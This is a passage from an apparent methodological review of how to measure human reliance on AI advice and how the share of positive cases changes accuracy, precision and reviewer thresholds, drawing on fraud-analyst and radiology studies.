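Both differences were statistically significant. With the dengue-heavy model, people abandoned a quarter of their correct answers when the model was wrong and fixed only 12% of their errors when it was right. With the balanced model, they abandoned 42% of their correct answers and fixed 55% of their errors. A researcher who looked only at RSR might conclude that people used the dengue-heavy model more wisely, because RSR measures how often they resisted wrong advice but not how often they resisted right advice.

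Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the model's bias and stopped relying on its advice. A simpler reason may be that the instructions described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe, yet the model kept diagnosing it. Ignoring that advice was reasonable given the instructions, but RAIR counts it as a failure whenever the fictional patient did have dengue.

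The experiment didn't test explanations, but it suggests that the mix of advice can change reliance a great deal, so explanation studies should use the same mix in every arm.

### Does a study need the first answer?

Asking reviewers to answer before they see the model's advice changes their job. A fraud analyst normally sees the order and the score together. An analyst who has to answer first must study the order without help, and may then be more careful or more reluctant to change their answer.

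*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others had to answer first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy or error rates. Guo and colleagues are less sure that the two groups were comparable, because the best results people could have achieved from their own judgements and the AI's predictions differed between the groups.

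In a long study, the initial answer to a case may not be independent of the AI either, because advice on earlier cases can influence it. As people in the disease experiment gained experience with the dengue-heavy model, they chose dengue more often even before seeing its advice.

Leaving out the first answer also makes reliance hard to measure, because people may agree with the AI without having relied on it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both the share of final answers that match the AI's and the share of initial disagreements in which people switch to the AI's answer. In the fraud example, reviewers who see only the recommendation end up agreeing with the model on 80 orders, but they already agreed on 66 of those before seeing any advice. They switched in 14 of the 34 initial disagreements, or 41%. With the explanation, agreement rises to 86% and switching to 59%.

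Marusich and colleagues didn't ask for first answers, so they couldn't tell whether a particular person had relied on a particular prediction. But they assigned people to groups at random, so the groups should have agreed with GPT-4o by coincidence equally often, and a difference in agreement between them still measures the effect of the explanations.

A data-only arm can also replace the first answer that reviewers give before seeing the advice. In the fraud example, on orders the model gets wrong, reviewers would be right 70% of the time unaided, 50% with the recommendation and 20% with the explanation. The recommendation therefore lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, and the explanation lowers it by another 30. This design seems a good choice for comparing explanations in realistic work because it doesn't change the reviewer's job, although it can't identify which individual decisions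 the advice changed.

### Reliance measured by its payoff

Like error rates, RAIR and RSR don't reflect how serious each mistake is. They can also give a sensible strategy a low score. In the fraud example, a reviewer who always followed the model would get 90 orders right, 10 more than either group, but would have an RSR of zero. Schemmer and colleagues agree that people should always follow a model that performs better than they do if its errors are random, because nobody could pick them out. Their measures are meant for models whose errors have a pattern that people might recognise.

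Guo and colleagues deal with both problems by comparing the real reviewer with an ideal one. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the reviewer adopts the model's recommendation. The ideal reviewer has the same information, including the real reviewer's first answer, and always chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff. Real reviewers over-rely if their reliance level is higher than the ideal reviewer's and under-rely if it is lower.

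The reviewer's shortfall then has two parts. To separate them, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal reviewer who has to follow the model exactly as often as the real one, but can choose the best cases in which to do so:

reliance loss = best possible payoff − best payoff at the real reviewer's reliance level

discrimination loss = best payoff at the real reviewer's reliance level − actual payoff

The first is the loss from following the model too often or too rarely. The second is the loss from following it in the wrong cases, and plays a similar role to a low d'. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the largest gain that the human and model together could achieve over the better of the two alone.

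In the fraud example, suppose each correct decision earns one point and the model is less accurate on gift orders. Ten of the 34 disagreements concern gifts, and the reviewer's first answer is right in six of them. The model is right in 23 of the other 24. The ideal reviewer would ignore the model on gifts and follow it otherwise, getting 29 of the disagreements right. With the 63 orders on which both were right from the start, that makes 92 points. The ideal reliance level is 24 of the 34 disagreements, or 71%.

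| | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 41% | 59% |
| Actual payoff | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Best payoff at that reliance level | 82.8 | 88.3 |
| Reliance loss | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| Discrimination loss | 2.8 | 8.3 |

By this definition, both groups follow the model too little. The explanation brought people closer to the right level, but they became worse at choosing when to follow the model. Judged by RSR, the same explanation caused serious over-reliance. A manager who saw the low RSR and told reviewers to trust the model less would probably make their decisions worse.

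Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they reanalyzed a study by Bansal and colleagues, which tested AI advice with explanations on LSAT questions. Explanations had improved people's answers when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal reviewer would, but this accounted for little of their shortfall, which was mostly discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend explanations that help people see where the AI is likely to fail, instead of ones that raise or lower their trust in general.

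The same method can show that an experiment had little chance of finding a benefit. In a study by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a model that was much better at the task than they were. Even an ideal participant would barely have done better than the model alone. A researcher could check for this with a small pilot before recruiting the remaining participants.

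It is hard to work out what an ideal reviewer could have known when every case is different, because the data contain no repeated cases from which to estimate the model's chance of being right. The main analysis by Guo and colleagues therefore lets the ideal reviewer learn from the actual outcome of each case. In the fraud example, this would raise the best possible payoff from 92 to 97, because the ideal reviewer would get every disagreement right. Some unavoidable mistakes would then count as discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues also tried grouping similar cases, which sets a lower and more realistic standard, and reached the same conclusions. Their finding that discrimination was the main problem is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for its size.

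A merchant could replace the single point per correct decision with its own costs, such as three times the order's value for a missed fraud. The two fraud studies don't provide the other data needed for the calculation, because the analysts who saw the model's score never gave an answer without it.

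## How the class mix changes accuracy and precision

Jesus and colleagues used a sample in which half the cases were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues object that the results may not carry over to the analysts' work, where the rate is 15%. Part of this dispute can be settled without another experiment. If analysts catch the same share of frauds and block the same share of honest customers at any mix, we can calculate what their accuracy and precision would have been at 15%.

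The calculations below assume that those two rates stay the same, though they may not. Fraud-study figures are calculated from the two studies' published TPRs and FPRs unless described as published.

### The 2021 results at 15% fraud

In the 2021 data-only arm, analysts caught 35.87% of frauds and approved 84.26% of legitimate orders. If half of the orders are fraudulent, their accuracy is the average of the two, 60.1%. At 15% fraud, it is 0.15 × 35.87% + 0.85 × 84.26%, or 77.0%. The table shows the same calculation for the other arms and reweights the later study in the opposite direction.

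| Arm | 2021 study, half fraud | 2021 study, 15% fraud | Later study, half fraud | Later study, about 15% fraud (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 60.1% | 77.0% | 65.0% | 76.6% |
| Data plus score | 52.7% | 72.1% | 68.7% | 82.2% |
| Plus SHAP | 59.5% | 79.5% | 63.9% | 81.9% |
| Plus TreeInterpreter | 56.4% | 78.1% | 64.2% | 80.9% |
| Plus LIME | 58.5% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 83.2% |

In the 2021 study, the data-only arm has the highest accuracy when half the cases are fraud, but falls below all three explanation arms when 15% are. Analysts with explanations missed more frauds and blocked fewer honest customers than analysts with data only. A percentage point of FPR affects accuracy as much as a percentage point of TPR on a balanced sample, but almost six times as much at 15% fraud, because there are that many more honest customers than frauds.

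One of the 2021 study's main findings, that analysts are most accurate with the data alone, therefore depends on the class mix. But the reverse ranking isn't well supported either. The differences in TPR and FPR between the arms weren't statistically significant, and at 15% fraud, LIME's 3.5-point lead over the data-only arm is smaller than its standard error of about 3.8 points.

Putting both studies at 15% removes part of their disagreement. The data-only arms are then almost identical, at 77.0% and 76.6%, and in both studies every explanation arm is more accurate than data only. The score arms still differ, at 72.1% and 82.2%, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. The later study counted escalated orders as correct, but this could explain at most 2.2 points of the gap, because analysts in its score arm escalated only 2.2% of orders. The rest must come from something other than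 the arithmetic of the mix, possibly chance.

### The prevalence at which two arms tie

A researcher can work out exactly where a ranking changes. Suppose one arm has both a higher TPR and a higher FPR than another, as data only does compared with each explanation arm. Call the differences ΔTPR and ΔFPR. At prevalence p, the first arm gains p × ΔTPR in accuracy from catching more positive cases and loses (1 − p) × ΔFPR from raising more false alarms. The arms tie when these are equal:

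p × ΔTPR = (1 − p) × ΔFPR

p = ΔFPR / (ΔTPR + ΔFPR)

For data only against SHAP, ΔTPR is 4.79 points and ΔFPR is 3.74 points, so the two arms are equally accurate when the share of fraud is 3.74 / 8.53, or about 44%. Data only ties with LIME at about 39% fraud and with TreeInterpreter at about 23%. Data only is more accurate above these values and less accurate below them. SHAP would have been more accurate than data only if the sample had contained 42% fraud instead of 50%.

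In the 2021 study, data only does better than the score alone at any class mix, because analysts with only the data caught more frauds and blocked fewer honest customers.

The tie points may be unreliable because the differences used to calculate them could easily be due to chance. A researcher can still use the formula to check quickly whether a disagreement about the class mix affects which arm is more accurate. If two arms tie at 39% prevalence and the real prevalence is between 10% and 20%, the researcher doesn't need a more precise figure to rank them by accuracy.

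### Accidental differences between arms

The mix can also vary between the arms of a single study. In the 2021 study, the data-only arm had less fraud than the score arm, and the accuracy gap between them shrinks from 11 points to about 7 when both are reweighted to half fraud. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, rearrange the accuracy formula to recover the mix from published rates:

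prevalence = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − TPR)

For data only, this gives (84.26 − 62.00) / (84.26 − 35.87), or 46%. For the score arm it gives 53%.

In both arms, accuracy falls by about half a percentage point for each percentage point increase in fraud prevalence. Reweighting every arm to the same prevalence keeps this effect from distorting the comparison between them.

The same arithmetic can reveal small misprints. For the 2021 TreeInterpreter arm, no whole-number counts totaling 300 orders or fewer fit all three published percentages. If analysts caught 38 of 149 frauds and blocked 19 of 150 legitimate orders, the accuracy and FPR would match, but the TPR would be 25.50% instead of the printed 25.55%. That slip is harmless, and Baygin and colleagues caution that a failed check doesn't show an error in the experiment. They also note that the prevalence formula becomes unreliable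 when TPR and specificity are close, because rounding then affects the answer too much.

### Approving everything

If 15% of orders are fraudulent, a merchant that approves every order is right 85% of the time. The most accurate arm in the later study, LIME, reached 83.2%, so by accuracy alone the merchant would do better approving every order than using analysts.

PDR gives the opposite result. If all orders have equal value, approving every order loses about 13% of attainable revenue, a larger loss than in any arm of the later study.

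The two measures give different results because flagging needs a higher precision to raise accuracy than to save money. Compared with approving everything, each order an analyst flags is either a fraud caught or an honest customer blocked. Flagging therefore raises accuracy only if precision, the share of flagged orders that are fraudulent, exceeds 50%. The highest published precision in the later study was 43.3%. A caught fraud saves three times the order's value, and a blocked honest order loses 0.8 times its value. Flagging therefore saves money as long as precision exceeds 0.8 / (3 + 0.8), or 21%, and the lowest published precision was 30.7%.

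The score arm of the 2021 study would fail even this easier test. At 15% fraud, its precision would be 18% and its PDR 13.8%, slightly worse than having no analysts. The same costs also remove LIME's lead in that study. PDR at 15% fraud would be 11.5% for SHAP, 11.6% for data only and 11.7% for LIME, practically a tie. Moving from a balanced sample to the natural mix changes which arm is most accurate, but the most accurate arm isn't necessarily the best for the merchant.

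Accuracy becomes even less useful when positives are rarer. Baygin and colleagues construct a test set of 10,000 cases with 100 positives. A rule that labels every case negative is right 99.0% of the time. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives but raises 495 false alarms is right only 94.9% of the time, yet few people would choose the first rule for detecting a disease.

### Precision when positives are rare

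Precision depends on prevalence because the flagged cases come from both classes. With prevalence p:

precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

Take the score arm of the later study, with its TPR of 49.3% and FPR of 12%, and suppose the analysts review 10,000 orders:

| Share of orders that are fraudulent | Frauds caught | Honest customers blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,465 | 600 | 80% |
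| 15% | 740 | 1,020 | 42% |
| 1% | 49 | 1,188 | 4% |

The analysts are equally good at the job in every row, but the share of blocked customers who are fraudsters falls from four in five when half of all customers are fraudsters to one in 25 when 1% are.

A change in the class mix can look like a change in performance. Precision in the 2021 data-only arm was about 70% when half the cases were fraud. The published precision for the later study's data-only arm was 30.7%. If the 2021 sample had contained 15% fraud, its precision would have been 29%, close to the later study's figure.

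Unlike accuracy, precision can't change the order of two arms as the mix changes, provided both arms have the same mix. Dividing flagged frauds by flagged legitimate orders gives:

flagged frauds / flagged legitimate orders = [p / (1 − p)] × (TPR / FPR)

The first factor is the same for both arms, so the arm with the higher ratio of TPR to FPR always has the higher precision. With the 2021 rates, the LIME arm has higher precision than the data-only arm at any prevalence. A balanced sample can therefore show which arm has the higher precision, but the precision it gives will be far above the precision in real work.

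When positives are very rare, most alerts are false even at a low FPR. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate*, an unreviewed manuscript, tests four models on 284,807 card payments, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. With thresholds chosen to keep the FPR at 1% or less, the models caught roughly 79% to 83% of the frauds. The most precise model reached 19% precision, so about four in five of its alerts were false. A reviewer who saw only those alerts would find fraud in 19% of them, about a hundred times the rate among all payments. Anyone reweighting a study's results therefore needs the prevalence among the cases that reviewers see.

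### Balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation

Researchers who distrust accuracy on skewed data often use another single number instead. The three most common alternatives behave differently when the class mix changes, and each implicitly assigns a weight to misses.

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of TPR and specificity. It equals the accuracy the same reviewers would have on a half-positive sample, so the "half fraud" columns in the first table are also balanced accuracies. It doesn't depend on prevalence. In the example with 100 positives in 10,000, the rule that labels every case negative scores 50% and the screening model scores 87.5%.

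Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight, so it weights the two errors differently when the classes differ in size. If positives are rare, each one makes up a larger share of its class, so missing one lowers the score more than a false alarm does. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, works this out for Youden's J, which is TPR plus specificity minus 1 and always ranks arms in the same order as balanced accuracy. If p is the share of cases that are positive, one miss counts as much as (1 − p)/p false alarms, which is 5.7 at 15% prevalence and 99 at 1%. Smits shows that the two errors count equally only when half of the cases are positive, although Youden wrote that his index assumes they are equally undesirable.

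Smits finds it hard to believe that anyone's real preferences work this way. If they did, a cancer doctor would worry less about missing lung cancer in men than in women, just because men get it more often. But he accepts the index for screening in a population where the disease is rare, since a false alarm may only lead to a visit to the doctor.

**F1** combines precision and TPR. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for missed positives:

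F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 changes with prevalence and leaves out the negative cases a reviewer correctly cleared. Baygin and colleagues show that 90 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms give an F1 of 0.90 whether the reviewer correctly cleared 10,000 negative cases or none. F1 also depends on which class the researcher calls positive. In another of their examples, swapping the labels raises F1 from 0.73 to 0.98 without changing any decisions.

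A balanced sample makes F1 particularly misleading. If half the orders are fraudulent, declining every order gives an F1 of 0.67, while analysts in the 2021 data-only arm would score 0.47.

**The Matthews correlation** (MCC) is the correlation between the reviewer's yes-or-no answers and the true labels. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. It uses all four cells of the table and doesn't depend on which class is called positive, but it does depend on prevalence. If q is the share of cases that the reviewer marks positive:

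MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

The next table applies each measure to the score arm of the later study. The last three columns show how many additional false alarms would cancel out the benefit of catching one more fraud. For F1, this number is (2 − F1)/F1. For MCC, it comes from how much one additional hit or false alarm changes the result of the formula above.

| Measure | Value at 50% fraud | Value at 15% | Value at 1% | Price of a miss at 50% | Price at 15% | Price at 1% |
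|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.7% | 82.2% | 87.6% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 68.7% | 68.7% | 68.7% | 1 | 5.7 | 99 |
| F1 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 26 |
| MCC | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 43 |

For the merchant, one miss is as bad as 3 / 0.8, or 3.75, false alarms, whatever the class mix. F1 and MCC come close to this ratio at 15% fraud only by coincidence. Their ratios also depend on how well the reviewers perform, so they weigh errors differently in two arms of the same study.

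Choosing a threshold by F1 can work badly when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Baygin and colleagues compare several thresholds for a model on 2,000 test cases, 10% of them positive, counting each miss as 20 false alarms. The threshold that maximised F1, at 0.74, had the highest weighted error total, equivalent to 473.5 false alarms per 1,000 cases. A threshold chosen to catch at least 95% of positives had the lowest total, 274, despite also having the lowest F1, 0.52. At an F1 of 0.74, maximising F1 implicitly treats a miss as only 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

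*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) uses decision theory to show the general result that accuracy is equivalent to giving each type of decision a fixed value, while precision, balanced accuracy and MCC are not. This is compatible with Smits's result, because balanced accuracy corresponds to a definite cost ratio at any one prevalence, but that ratio changes with prevalence. The general result does not make accuracy the right choice for fraud review, because accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, while a miss costs the merchant almost four times as much.

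Accuracy on the balanced sample ranks arms as if a miss in practice cost as much as 5.7 false alarms, while accuracy at the natural mix ranks them as if it cost the same as one. For the merchant, a miss costs as much as 3.75 false alarms, which is closer to the first figure. Accuracy on a sample with about 40% fraud would rank the arms in the same order as PDR at 15% fraud with equal order values. Amarasinghe and colleagues avoided the problem by using PDR, but a researcher who adopted their natural mix and still reported accuracy would match the merchant's priorities less closely than one who reported accuracy on the balanced sample.

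### The case for a balanced sample

The best argument for balancing is that experts' time is scarce and positive cases provide most of the information about misses. Analysts in the later study's score arm took 51.3 seconds per order, or about 70 orders an hour. In an hour, an analyst would therefore review 10 or 11 fraudulent orders at a 15% fraud rate, or 35 in a balanced sample.

Medical researchers face more extreme class imbalance. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* used 500 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and defends this mix as efficient and less burdensome. If only 1% of the mammograms had shown cancer, each of the 17 radiologists would have had to read 25,000 to see the same 250 cancers.

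Balancing doesn't improve every estimate, though. The next table gives approximate standard errors for an arm of 500 orders, calculated from the score arm's rates and assuming all orders are equal in value. The last two rows are for results reweighted to 15% fraud.

| Quantity | Natural mix (75 frauds) | Balanced sample (250 frauds) |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 5.8 points | 3.2 points |
| FPR | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
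| Accuracy at 15% fraud | 1.6 points | 1.8 points |
| PDR at 15% fraud | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

A balanced sample gives a slightly worse estimate of accuracy at work, because legitimate orders carry 85% of the weight and the sample contains fewer of them. But it gives a better estimate of PDR, in which missed frauds matter more. The improvement is about as large as that from doubling the number of orders at the natural mix.

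Researchers who use a balanced sample have to reweight the results before describing performance at work. As Grunau and Linn explain, when researchers select cases by their true status, only the totals within each true class are meaningful. Researchers can put the TPR, the FPR and the real prevalence into the formulas for accuracy and precision. For a measure such as PDR, where orders differ in value, it is easier to weight each order. If half the sample is fraud but the real rate is 15%, each fraudulent order counts 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3 times and each legitimate order counts 0.85 / 0.5 = 1.7 times.

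The class mix can have a large effect on accuracy and precision. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, had six radiologists read 129 malignant and 129 benign cases, first without AI and then with it. The TPR rose from 94.2% to 96.3%, specificity from 64.0% to 71.6% and accuracy from 79.1% to 83.9%, although none of these gains was statistically significant. If only 10% of lesions were malignant, accuracy would rise from 67% to 74%, an apparent gain of 7 points instead of 5. Precision would rise from 23% to 27%, compared with 72% to 77% on the balanced sample. Unlike in the fraud studies, accuracy falls here as positives become rarer, because these radiologists did better on malignant cases than on benign ones.

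Reweighting also assumes that the cases within each class resemble those reviewers see at work. Kwon and colleagues took every eligible cancer and a random sample of eligible benign lesions, which is a sound method, but they excluded anything smaller than 5 mm. Their rates are therefore weak evidence about smaller lesions at any prevalence. A balanced fraud sample filled out with old, well-documented frauds would have a similar problem if those were easier to spot than new ones.

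Reweighting also cannot correct for reviewers who adjust their threshold to the class mix. Kwon and colleagues told their radiologists that about half the cases were malignant, to reduce the risk that an undisclosed mix would distort their thresholds.

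## Whether reviewers behave differently when positives are rare

Reweighting a balanced study to the natural mix only works if reviewers would catch the same share of frauds and block the same share of honest customers at either mix, and often they wouldn't. In many experiments, people missed a larger share of positive cases when those cases were rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

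In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures a bit like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar pattern in breast radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published error rates.

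| | Clinic, about 1% cancer | Laboratory, 50% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 27% |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Decision threshold (c) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

Reweighting the laboratory results would have badly underestimated the misses in the clinic. Reweighting can't change the TPR, so it predicts that the radiologists would miss 12% of cancers, when they actually missed 30%. It also predicts an accuracy of 73%, compared with 80% in the clinic. Only the predicted precision is close, at 3.2% compared with 3.4% in the clinic, because the TPR and FPR fell by similar proportions.

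The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory cases weren't real patients. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them more careful in the clinic. That is reasonable, but it may also be harder to concentrate in a busy clinic. A rough calculation that treats every reading as independent puts the difference in c at about three standard errors and the difference in d' at only about 1.4. The evidence for a stricter threshold is therefore stronger than the evidence for worse discrimination.

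### A stricter threshold or worse discrimination

In 2003, Gur and colleagues varied prevalence in a laboratory experiment on reading medical images and found no significant effect on accuracy. Evans and colleagues describe this result as no change in the area under the ROC curve (AUC). But AUC measures only discrimination, so it would miss a change in threshold. Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings changed with prevalence in a way that fits a change in threshold.

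The 2003 result still gives researchers who report AUC from an enriched sample (one with extra positive cases) some reason to expect a similar AUC at lower prevalence, but not a similar TPR or FPR.

Later evidence mostly agrees. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, each between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and one near 50%. At low prevalence, people's thresholds were stricter by 1.80 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval: 1.46 to 2.14). Discrimination differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which wasn't significant. Professionals and novices didn't differ reliably.

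The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. It would probably also be smaller in fraud review, where prevalence drops only from 50% to 15%, whereas most of the low-prevalence conditions in the studies were between 2% and 5%. The shift grew by 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence, which implies a shift of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 standard deviations for fraud review. This is only a guess, because few of the studies tested a prevalence between 10% and 30%.

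One exception is *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013), in which radiologists and novices looked for three kinds of lesion with prevalences from 2% to 40%. Novices missed all three about equally often, and radiologists missed more of the most common kind.

Feedback seems to matter a great deal. The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. In those, the effect reversed, and people counted more borderline items as belonging to a category as it became rarer. Fraud review is arguably closer to sorting than to searching, since the analyst weighs facts about one order. So it is risky to assume that analysts will become stricter when fraud is rare, especially if they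 don't find out which orders were fraudulent.

### Why people miss rare cases

Researchers have proposed several causes, and a reviewer could be subject to all of them. The first is the stricter threshold.

Reviewers may also stop looking too soon when they expect few positives. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two experiments by Reed and colleagues, each with 22 radiologists. It covers sessions in which the radiologists read 30 chest X-rays after being told that 9, 15 or 22 were abnormal. The true number was always 15. They spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they expected the fewest abnormal ones, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected the most. Expectations alone can therefore change how long people look. But looking longer may not help. Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues note in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns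 of visual search and decision-making* that earlier chest X-ray studies found no difference in accuracy.

A third possibility is habit. Someone who has pressed "no" fifty times in a row may press it again before they can stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* with 20 people who searched pictures for tools. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

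| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff conclude that prevalence doesn't affect misses when people can correct themselves. But they had only ten people per group, so the rise in misses from 4% to 10% could be a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. Habit is also less likely to explain misses in fraud review. Their participants made 1,400 decisions at under three seconds each, while the fraud analysts averaged at least 43 seconds in every arm. An undo button is still an easy precaution.

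Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose a fourth cause of missed targets, mind wandering, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They base this on a study of 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence.

If reviewers stop too soon when fraud is rare, a list of suspicious features could direct them to a fact they would have skipped. The explanation would then help more than it does when fraud is common, and a study with a balanced sample would underestimate its value. If reviewers see the fact but want more evidence, showing it to them again may not help much.

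### Majority votes and feedback

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because prevalence can push them all towards the same error. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew the share of cancerous cells in each block and got no feedback during the main task. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more.

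To see why, suppose each of three reviewers is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The majority's error rate is higher than each reviewer's error rate, p, when p is above 50% and lower when p is below 50%. A miss rate of 51.1% is just above 50%, so on these assumptions a majority of seven would raise it only to about 52%. The effect would be larger in fraud review. Analysts in the 2021 data-only arm missed 64% of frauds, and a majority of three such analysts would miss 71%. The majority would also block 7% of honest customers instead of 16%, so voting would act like a stricter threshold for blocking.

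Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images came with feedback. Among the images without feedback, 20% showed cancerous cells for every participant. Among those with feedback, the share was 20% for some participants and 50% for others. Some participants answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

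With 20% positive feedback, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and had a false alarm rate of about 10% to 15%. With 50% positive feedback, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer together. Epping and colleagues show the individual rates for the 50% condition only in a chart.

They treat the higher miss rate as a cognitive bias that balanced feedback corrects. But participants may simply have responded sensibly to the prizes, which depended only on the images with feedback. At the middle of the reported ranges, participants with 20% feedback had a d' of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.4. With that d' and 20% prevalence, the c that maximises the accuracy of yes-or-no answers is about 0.9, which means missing 58% of the cancerous cells. Participants therefore called more cells cancerous than would have maximised their chance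 of a prize. With 50% feedback, the best c is 0, and both error rates would be about 23%.

Balancing the feedback also changed how often participants saw cancerous cells overall. Those with balanced feedback saw them in about 30% of all images, compared with 20% for the others, so feedback wasn't the only difference between the groups.

Because people gave probabilities, Epping and colleagues could correct the threshold afterwards. They adjusted each person's probabilities using the images with known answers, averaged nine people's judgements of each image, and adjusted the averages again. In the group with 20% feedback, this cut misses to about 9%, compared with 28% for a simple vote of nine people. The false alarm rate was about 3%. The method is promising for labelling data, but a merchant that pays one analyst to review each order would have only one judgement per order and nothing to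 average.

### Whether the balanced sample misled the fraud analysts

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts' prior beliefs may have affected the 2021 results. Analysts who expected little fraud could have made worse decisions on a sample that was half fraudulent. The team didn't test this, but the published rates allow a rough check.

The analysts seem to have kept a threshold suited to their normal work. In all five arms that the studies share, their threshold was stricter on the balanced sample than in the later study, which is the opposite of what the prevalence effect predicts. The differences are small, and the later study's escalations make them harder to interpret, but there is no sign that the analysts adapted to the extra fraud.

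This explains many of the missed frauds but little of the low accuracy. With the same d' and a neutral threshold, analysts in the data-only arm would have missed 37% of frauds instead of 64%. They would also have blocked more honest customers, so their accuracy on a half-fraudulent sample would have risen only from 60.1% to 62.6%. In the score arm, accuracy would have risen from 52.7% to 53.6%. A mistaken belief about the mix therefore can't explain why analysts did worse with the score, because the two arms differed mainly in discrimination.

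The analysts may also have misread the score because of the resampling. Going from 15% to 50% fraud multiplies the odds of fraud at every score by 5.7. If 10% of orders with a certain score are fraudulent in the analysts' normal work, 39% are in the balanced sample. An analyst who had learned from experience what a score means would therefore underestimate the risk in the sample. Higher scores would still mean more risk, so this too should mostly affect the threshold.

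### Rare positives and AI advice

Yes-or-no advice has the same problem, because the precision of an AI's alerts depends on the share of positives. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, provide an example. They recruited 645 people without requiring medical training. Most of them searched 200 mammograms with the help of red boxes from a simulated AI. Twelve of the mammograms, or 6%, contained a cancer. The boxes marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group, and only some participants knew that percentage.

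Telling people the percentage didn't change how many cancers they missed, but it increased false alarms in the 33% and 67% groups and lowered d' overall. One possible reason is that people misunderstood the number. In the 83% group, the AI put boxes on 10 of the 12 cancers but also on 47 of the 188 healthy mammograms, so only 17% of the boxes marked a cancer. Someone who took 83% to be the chance that a box was right would trust the boxes far too much. However, telling people the percentage had no effect on false alarms in the 83% group, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation.

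If half of the mammograms had contained cancer, 71% of the same AI's boxes would have been correct. Participants in a balanced study would learn to trust alerts that are mostly false in practice, and any explanation of those alerts would seem more reliable than it is.

The order in which people see the case and the advice can also matter when positives are rare. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) found fewer misses when people searched before seeing the AI's marks, with no increase in false alarms.

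None of these experiments varied prevalence while giving explanations to only some reviewers, so they can't show whether the benefit of an explanation changes when positives become rare.

### What to tell participants

Reviewers can't choose a sensible threshold unless they know roughly how common positives are and how bad each kind of error is. If the researcher doesn't tell them, they have to guess, and a reviewer who misses many positives may just have assumed different values from the researcher. It would be unfair to blame those misses on poor judgement or on the explanation.

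Telling people how rare positives are doesn't remove the prevalence effect. The students in the blood-cell experiments knew the prevalence and still missed half of the rare cells. Fleck and Mitroff even warned participants not to answer "no" automatically. Disclosure is useful because the researcher then knows what participants believed about the prevalence and can interpret their thresholds accordingly.

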